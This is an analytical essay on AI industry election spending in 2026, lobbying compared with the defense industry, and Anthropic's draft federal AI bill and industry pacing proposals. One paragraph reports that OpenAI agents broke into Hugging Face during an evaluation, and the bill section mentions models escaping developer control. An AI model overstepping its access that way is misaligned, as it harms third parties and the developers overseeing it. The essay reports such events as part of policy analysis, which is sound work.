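Leading the Future tried to make an example of Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who once worked for the data company Palantir. Bores co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where that primary usually decides the seat. An early ad against him warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules".

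Bores complained that the attacks would deter other legislators from regulating AI, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*. Groups that Anthropic helped fund then defended him and outspent his attackers nearly two to one.

Bores's rivals then attacked him over the help. At a debate in June, Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, accused Bores of telling voters only "half the story" by leaving out Anthropic's support (Fortune (2026)). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told Bores he was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" (Fortune).

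Lasher won on June 23 with 39.1 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies that he wouldn't be taking his cues "from either of you" (Fortune).

Published figures for AI money in this race range from about $18 million to $29 million, mostly because they cover different groups and dates.

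| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over $17.6 million | Leading the Future, and groups with Anthropic money, six days before the vote | Brown and colleagues |
| $21.3 million | Leading the Future and Public First | Sledge |
| Over $23 million | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic | WYSU |
| $27.4 million | Leading the Future, and all pro-Bores groups linked to Anthropic | AInauten |
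| Over $29 million | All AI and technology groups | WYSU |
| Over $40 million | All outside groups, including those with no connection to AI | Sataua |

Sataua reports $8.1 million in spending against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him, which together match the $23 million. The $27.4 million probably also includes the $3.3 million spent on Bores by the super PAC of Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor. Sledge's total for the two networks is about $2 million lower than Sataua's, perhaps because he used different filings.

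It isn't clear that Leading the Future's $8.1 million in spending caused Bores to lose. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, said that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Calvin has an obvious reason to say so, and he gives no credit to the $19 million that other groups spent promoting Bores. Lasher would have been a strong candidate even without the outside spending, because the Democratic establishment supported him, according to West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”*.

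The money didn't keep a supporter of regulation out of the seat, whatever its effect on Bores. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety, and he supports a moratorium on data centers. Leading the Future could still tell other candidates that its target had lost, but it didn't claim credit when Axios asked about the result.

### A cautious general election

The AI groups spent much less after June. The two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, Sledge found a few days before the vote. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). It spent about $10 million on the general election in all, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20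 million left (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026).

The South Carolina bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centers, spent $4.8 million on her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 percent to 46.7. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives a figure of $4.1 million and notes that some of it paid for Graham's primary runoff. So the industry's largest bet on the general election was smaller than it looks, though it was still several times larger than its others. These are the other contested races in which the two networks spent at least $250,000 on a candidate, according to Sataua and White:

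| Race | Money from AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
| Florida 25th District | Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R); Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
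| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, a group of technology workers and activists: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the Republicans it backed in Alabama and Florida also lost. A third group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and all four lost. Democrats had a very good year, and they won in South Carolina and the first five races in the table, whichever AI group had helped or opposed them. The candidates' parties alone would have predicted these results better than the AI groups' spending alone.

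Some donors had lost faith before the election. On October 5, Charles (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said AI money in politics was clearly not working. A few days earlier, Stan (2026) had reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman had told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. He called the matter "so much of a distraction".

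### Why win rates mislead

Fairshake told a crypto newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favorites, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to the losing side.

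A group can reach almost any win rate by spending small sums on candidates who are sure to win. Suppose it spends $10,000 on each of 90 safe candidates and $5 million on each of ten candidates in close races. If all ten lose, the group can still say that 90 percent of its candidates won, although it spent 98 percent of its money on candidates who lost.

Those small sums may still be useful to the industry. A member in a safe seat will vote on AI bills for years and may remember who helped. But the money didn't put that member in Congress. Crypto and AI groups together spent in 105 contests whose result was never in doubt. These made up 61 percent of all the contests they spent in, but only 18 percent of the money went to them.

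The record in close races is more informative, but it doesn't measure the effect of the money either. Fairshake's candidates won 10 out of 18, about what you would expect from tossing a coin. Whether that is a good result depends on whether the candidates were slightly behind or slightly ahead when Fairshake chose them. To measure the effect of the spending, researchers would have to estimate how each candidate would have done without it.

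### How weapons makers spend

Defense companies give modest sums to many members of both parties and employ many lobbyists, but they rarely try to defeat a candidate. From 2017 to 2022, 57 percent of the industry's contributions went to Republicans and 43 percent to Democrats.

A company can't give its own money to a congressional candidate, so it sets up a political action committee funded by voluntary gifts from its employees. The committee can generally give a candidate $5,000 for the primary and $5,000 for the general election. MapLight, which tracks money in politics, studied the committees of Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman while the three companies were competing to build the B-21 bomber. In the 2014 election cycle, the three committees together gave an average of $12,838 to each member of the House, but $27,000 to each member of the subcommittee that writes the defense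 spending bill, about 90 percent of the $30,000 they could legally give.

The same three companies spent $49.9 million on lobbying in 2013 and $41.3 million in 2014. Only some of that was for the bomber, since these companies sell the government hundreds of other things. The defense industry employed 869 lobbyists in the 2022 cycle, and 627 of them, or 72 percent, had worked for a member of Congress, a congressional committee or a federal agency. These former government employees know which official decides a question and often know the official personally. Taxpayers for Common Sense adds that legislators and their staff may hope for lobbying jobs themselves.

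Lobbyists can get results that voters never hear about and that don't depend on who wins an election. Northrop Grumman spent $10.9 million on lobbying in 2023, and that year's defense authorization act included a provision it had sought. The provision lets the Pentagon raise the price of existing fixed-price contracts to cover inflation, a risk that contractors normally accept when they sign.

Weapons makers have good reasons to avoid the crypto industry's method. Federal contractors can't legally give to super PACs, although their executives can. More importantly, a contractor has to ask the same committees for money every year, as Rockwell did for the B-1, and a member who survives a $10 million attack will still be there. AI developers have less to lose because Congress doesn't approve their budgets.

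### The two industries on the same basis

Election spending is counted in two-year cycles, while companies report lobbying quarterly, so comparisons between industries often mix different time periods. The table shows both over two years, with lobbying calculated by doubling a single year's spending (2023 for defense and 2025 for AI).

| Two-year cycle | Defense industry | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Election money, midterm | $34.8 million (2022) | $79 million (2026) |
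| Election money, presidential year | $53.6 million (2020) | – |
| Lobbying | About $278 million | About $102 million |
| Lobbying per dollar of midterm election money | $8.00 | $1.30 |

AI groups spent about twice as much on the midterms as the defense industry did four years earlier, even after inflation, but AI companies spent much less than the defense industry on lobbying. The AI lobbying total, from WYSU, covers only Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Adding Amazon and Microsoft would raise it, and excluding Alphabet's and Meta's lobbying on subjects other than AI would lower it. The election totals aren't fully comparable either, because the defense total includes employees' gifts to candidates and the AI total covers only super PACs.

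The AI total also combines money spent for opposing aims. Leading the Future had spent $23.5 million on elections by July. Its $10 million for the general election brought that to about $34 million, nearly the same as the entire defense industry's total in 2022. The true figure may be higher, because the network also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group says this broke federal disclosure rules.

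Election spending, like lobbying, is cheap for companies of this size. The AI industry could easily afford to spend ten times as much on elections if it thought that would protect it from a pause.

### What the money did to voters

In the general election, AI money probably changed very few results. The groups avoided most close races, and the candidates they supported mostly did as well as the rest of their party. In South Carolina, the money may even have reduced Graham's vote, because it inspired her opponent's nickname for her. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centers. On election day, voters backed nearly every local measure against data centers.

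Money is more likely to affect the result in primaries, where voters can't choose by party and many know little about the candidates. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs in 2026, and $30.8 million of it backed winners. But in the AI industry's most expensive primary, Bores came close to winning despite $8.1 million of attacks. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and won.

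### Are legislators afraid?

The effect on people already in office could be larger, but there is much less evidence about it, because a member of Congress who decides not to sponsor an AI bill doesn't have to tell anyone and may not admit the reason. Congress failed to regulate AI in 2026, but it also failed to pass most other legislation. Bores predicted that the attacks on him would frighten other legislators. That is reasonable, but he was campaigning as the victim of those attacks, so he had an interest in saying it.

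Crypto offers a better-documented case. *Crypto CEOs Who Spent the Last Few Years Bootlicking Trump* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in 2024, as the industry was preparing to spend heavily, a group of Democrats urged Vice President Kamala Harris to be friendlier to crypto, and that she was during her presidential campaign. The motive could have been fear of that spending, but it could also have been hope for donations or for the votes of people who own crypto.

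When Brown ran again in 2026, crypto groups spent at least $55 million to stop him, but he won. Their lobbyists have since met "a wall of resentment" among Democrats, who will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026). Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat whose 2024 Senate campaign the industry supported with about $10 million, predicted that the lobbyists were finished. Sheila Warren, a former head of a crypto trade group, called the campaign against Brown "boneheaded".

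Angry statements are easy to make, and Gallego may still vote for the industry's bills. But the threat depended on a reputation for ending careers, and Brown's return badly damaged that reputation. Leading the Future never had one like it. Its one famous target lost to a man with similar views on AI, and New York's moratorium on data centers followed three weeks later.

A researcher could test for fear by comparing legislators at serious risk of losing their next primary with those who aren't, and checking whether the first group sponsored fewer AI bills after August 2025. Even a clear difference might have another cause, because legislators at risk are usually cautious about everything.

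Campaigners for a pause may have more to fear from lobbying, the defense industry's approach, than from super PACs. A pause is a simple idea that many voters have an opinion about, so a member of Congress who opposes it because of a donation takes a risk. Few voters will notice how a long bill defines a dangerous model, or a sentence that overrides state laws, and lobbyists are good at changing these details. Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times what it spent a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, nearly double. Northrop Grumman was spending about $2.7 million a quarter in 2023.

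## Divisions among weapons makers and among AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI often ask legislators for different things. Unlike the ten firms in Olson's example, real companies rarely lose equally from a limit. The resulting split may help campaigners for restraint, or it may only change which product the companies sell.

### When a divided industry helps campaigners

A company may break with its industry because it can sell a substitute. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it was already working on replacements. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol the following year. The split helped because the replacements did much less damage to the ozone layer.

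If a law requires safety tests that one developer already runs, only its competitors have to spend more. A company that sells to the public may also decide that a dangerous product is bad for its reputation, even if the product makes money.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes alliances between groups that want the same law for different reasons. Baptists want liquor stores closed on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers want them closed because they can then sell more whiskey. The two groups can get the law passed without liking or trusting each other, but people can still drink on Sundays. Campaigners who rely on a friendly company run the same risk, because the company may want a law that changes who sells the product but not how much of it there is.

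### The B-1's rivals

President Carter could cancel the B-1 bomber in 1977 partly because he had the cruise missile as an alternative. Boeing went on to build more than 1,700 nuclear cruise missiles for B-52s to carry. The cancellation was a victory for opponents who thought the B-1 was a waste of money, but not for those who wanted fewer nuclear weapons.

After Reagan revived the B-1, its opponents tried again to stop it. On July 13, 1983, Senator Edward Kennedy, a sponsor of the nuclear freeze resolution, proposed removing the B-1's funding from the defense authorization bill and increasing funding for the stealth bomber. According to Voteview, the Senate voted 68 to 30 to table his amendment, which killed it without a direct vote.

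The amendment let senators oppose the B-1 and still support a new bomber, so it should have appealed to those afraid of looking weak on defense. But the stealth bomber was secret and years from flying, while the B-1 already had suppliers at work in 48 states.

The manufacturers were also less divided than the choice of planes suggests. Rockwell led the B-1 program and Northrop the stealth bomber, but General Electric made the engines for both. Boeing supplied electronics for the B-1, built large sections of the stealth bomber, and made the cruise missiles. A supplier with work on every candidate has little reason to help campaigners oppose any of them. The Air Force got all three weapons. It bought 21 stealth bombers instead of the planned 132, but mainly because they were extremely expensive and the Cold War had ended.

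### General Electric and the INFACT boycott

General Electric (GE) may have given up much of its weapons work to protect its reputation. In 1986 INFACT, a group that had led the American boycott of Nestlé over infant formula, started a boycott of GE. Households could boycott GE's light bulbs and refrigerators, and hospitals could boycott its scanners, whereas Northrop sold no consumer products. In March 1992 INFACT's film about GE, *Deadly Deception*, won an Academy Award, and its director used her speech to promote the boycott. That November GE agreed to sell its aerospace business to Martin Marietta for about $3 billion. INFACT declared victory after the sale closed in April 1993.

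The timing fits INFACT's account, but most of the other evidence doesn't. In the boycott's first year GE bought RCA, which had a large military electronics business. By 1992 weapons budgets were falling, and companies with other businesses were getting out of weapons work. Ford sold its aerospace division in 1990 and IBM sold its military systems business in 1994, though neither faced a comparable boycott. GE also kept making military jet engines. It took part of its payment in stock that it could convert into nearly a quarter of Martin Marietta, a stake it would hardly have wanted if its main aim was to stop being associated with weapons.

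Earlier in 1992, GE had given up its contract to run a government plant in Florida that made parts for nuclear warheads. This smaller decision is better evidence that the boycott influenced GE, because the contract was a tiny part of GE's business but featured heavily in INFACT's publicity.

Even if the boycott caused both decisions, it didn't stop the work. Martin Marietta took over the Florida plant and the aerospace business. The company sold almost nothing to households, so campaigners couldn't easily boycott it.

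### State AI laws and federal preemption

AI companies have disagreed most openly over state laws. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for avoiding a catastrophe, describe how they assessed new models, and report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar. Much of the industry instead wanted federal preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The table shows where five companies stood in 2025.

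| Company | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed it before it passed | Criticized an early version, welcomed the final law | Opposed it without a strong federal law |
| OpenAI | Wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead | Welcomed the final law | Asked for it |
| Google | Left the opposition mostly to trade groups | Left the opposition mostly to trade groups | Asked for it |
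| Meta | Called it a positive step once signed | Helped found an industry alliance that opposed it | Lobbied for it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Warned that it would hurt startups | Opposed it | One of its strongest supporters |

A rule that applies to every company can still favor large ones. If safety testing cost every developer $100 million a year, it would take about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a startup that takes in $200 million. If the rule drove away competitors who would have taken even 1 percent of Anthropic's sales, the company would gain far more than it paid.

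SB 53, by contrast, applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This weakens both the argument of Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in many startups, and the suspicion that Anthropic backed the law to keep small rivals out. Anthropic published a safety policy in 2023, so SB 53 required little change from it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta had published policies too.

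The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had that ban removed in negotiations before she signed the bill, and the law that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed was mostly about disclosure.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a provision that would have frozen state AI laws, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had publicly opposed the provision. Its supporters then continued their campaign in the elections. Microsoft's Brad Smith complained that the United States was regulating AI without clear rules.

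AI companies find it easier to agree on promises. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic also drafted a federal law and gave the draft to a few congressional offices. Politico published it on October 16.

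Anthropic's draft bill would require independent evaluators to check developers' models and practices. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model. The draft would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, but not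 child safety or civil rights laws.

Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill already in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. Their earlier discussion draft included independent audits, whistleblower protections and a three-year preemption of state laws on model development, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

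*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) is the best summary of the complaints. The FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected these evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. When deciding whether to block a model, the court would give no special weight to the views of the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. But Nathan Calvin of Encode AI pointed out that the draft didn't require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

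The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. Commerce could never set its own standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. This reliance on Congress is odd for Anthropic, because Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

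Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and the use of AI to automate AI research.

In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved just as badly could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's draft sets a demanding test for blocking a model. Under it, Commerce couldn't have blocked the model over the July incident. It would have had to convince a judge that the much larger disaster Amodei feared was imminent.

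### Anthropic's answer

An Anthropic spokesperson first said the draft bill contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. A few days later Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, gave a longer answer. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

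Cimino promised to rewrite the section on preemption so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He defended the role of the courts because officials could abuse the power to halt a model, but he agreed that the bar shouldn't be so high that officials never use that power. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

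California's SB 53 is weak support for those thresholds. It uses them to define which disasters companies must plan for, long before one is likely, while the draft would use them to decide when the government may step in.

Mowshowitz thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He pointed out that the government had already done this informally, and badly, with Anthropic's Fable 5. That experience gives Anthropic a reason to want judges involved and everyone else a reason to want a proper procedure.

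### Sincere support or commercial advantage?

Many people in the industry think Anthropic wants rules that hurt its competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". The company says it wants rules because AI is dangerous. Both explanations could be true, since a company can sincerely support a law that also helps its business.

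If Anthropic only wanted an advantage, it should back rules that burden its rivals more than itself. SB 53 is a poor example of such a rule, for the reasons above. Anthropic's opposition to preemption in 2025 is even harder to explain this way, because state laws applied to Anthropic too and opposing preemption made it enemies in the White House. In September 2026 it promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, without waiting for its competitors to do so.

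Anthropic has more than once resisted the rules most likely to stop a dangerous model, which suggests that its support for regulation isn't purely about safety. In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a tougher bill than SB 53, Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of the state's power to act before harm occurred. After they weakened the bill, Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, which was more than OpenAI, Google or Meta would say. The governor vetoed it. Anthropic also criticized the RAISE Act before Hochul softened it, and its own 2026 draft made blocking a model very difficult.

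A third explanation fits this pattern better. Anthropic seems willing to accept duties to disclose and test, including some that cost it money, but it doesn't trust officials with the power to stop its work. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. A high bar for blocking models gives Anthropic no particular advantage over OpenAI, its main rival, because it would protect OpenAI just as well.

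Amodei's position became stronger after the leak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He may have changed his mind or been responding to the criticism and to an election that Democrats had just won. A better test of his views will be whether Anthropic's next draft gives the Commerce Department more power.

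Anthropic's private lobbying might also help settle the question. In October, sources told Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had held up a Senate bill on advanced AI from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, according to Newsquawk. Anthropic could have been holding out for a stronger bill or a weaker one.

### Slowing down if everyone else does

None of these laws requires a pause, so a developer could publish its safety plan, pass an audit and start training a more capable model the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

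He does want to slow down. In September he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In November he asked for legislation with a speed limit to keep AI from taking over the work of building its successors.

Sam Altman told OpenAI employees in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Within days he also endorsed Amodei's idea of pacing and said it would be worth the cost (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). Karpf notes that Elon Musk responded favorably too. In January, Demis Hassabis, then head of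 Google DeepMind, had said he would probably favor a pause if every company and country took part.

The most specific proposal came on November 22 from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He suggested that developers agree on shared ceilings and not cross them until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展"限速"，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026). He didn't say where the first ceiling should be or when it should start. Altman called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time.

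The ceilings would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026)). A perplexity of 10 means the model's prediction is about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a ceiling on ability would be a minimum perplexity. But developers can also improve a model by training it to use tools and work through long tasks, which may not lower its perplexity, so a limit would need other measures too, as Pachocki recognized.

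A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

Companies give up little by making statements like these as long as the others don't agree, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that agreement will be very difficult. If each of six developers were 80 percent likely to sign and decided independently, the chance that all six would sign is only about one in four. In practice, each signature would probably make the next more likely. But competitors who agree to limit their products may break antitrust law, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

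Congress could solve both problems by imposing the same limit on every American developer. Congress couldn't bind Chinese companies, so a developer could still say its condition hadn't been met. But if OpenAI or Anthropic lobbied against the limit because of American rivals, campaigners could quote the company's own essays to Congress.
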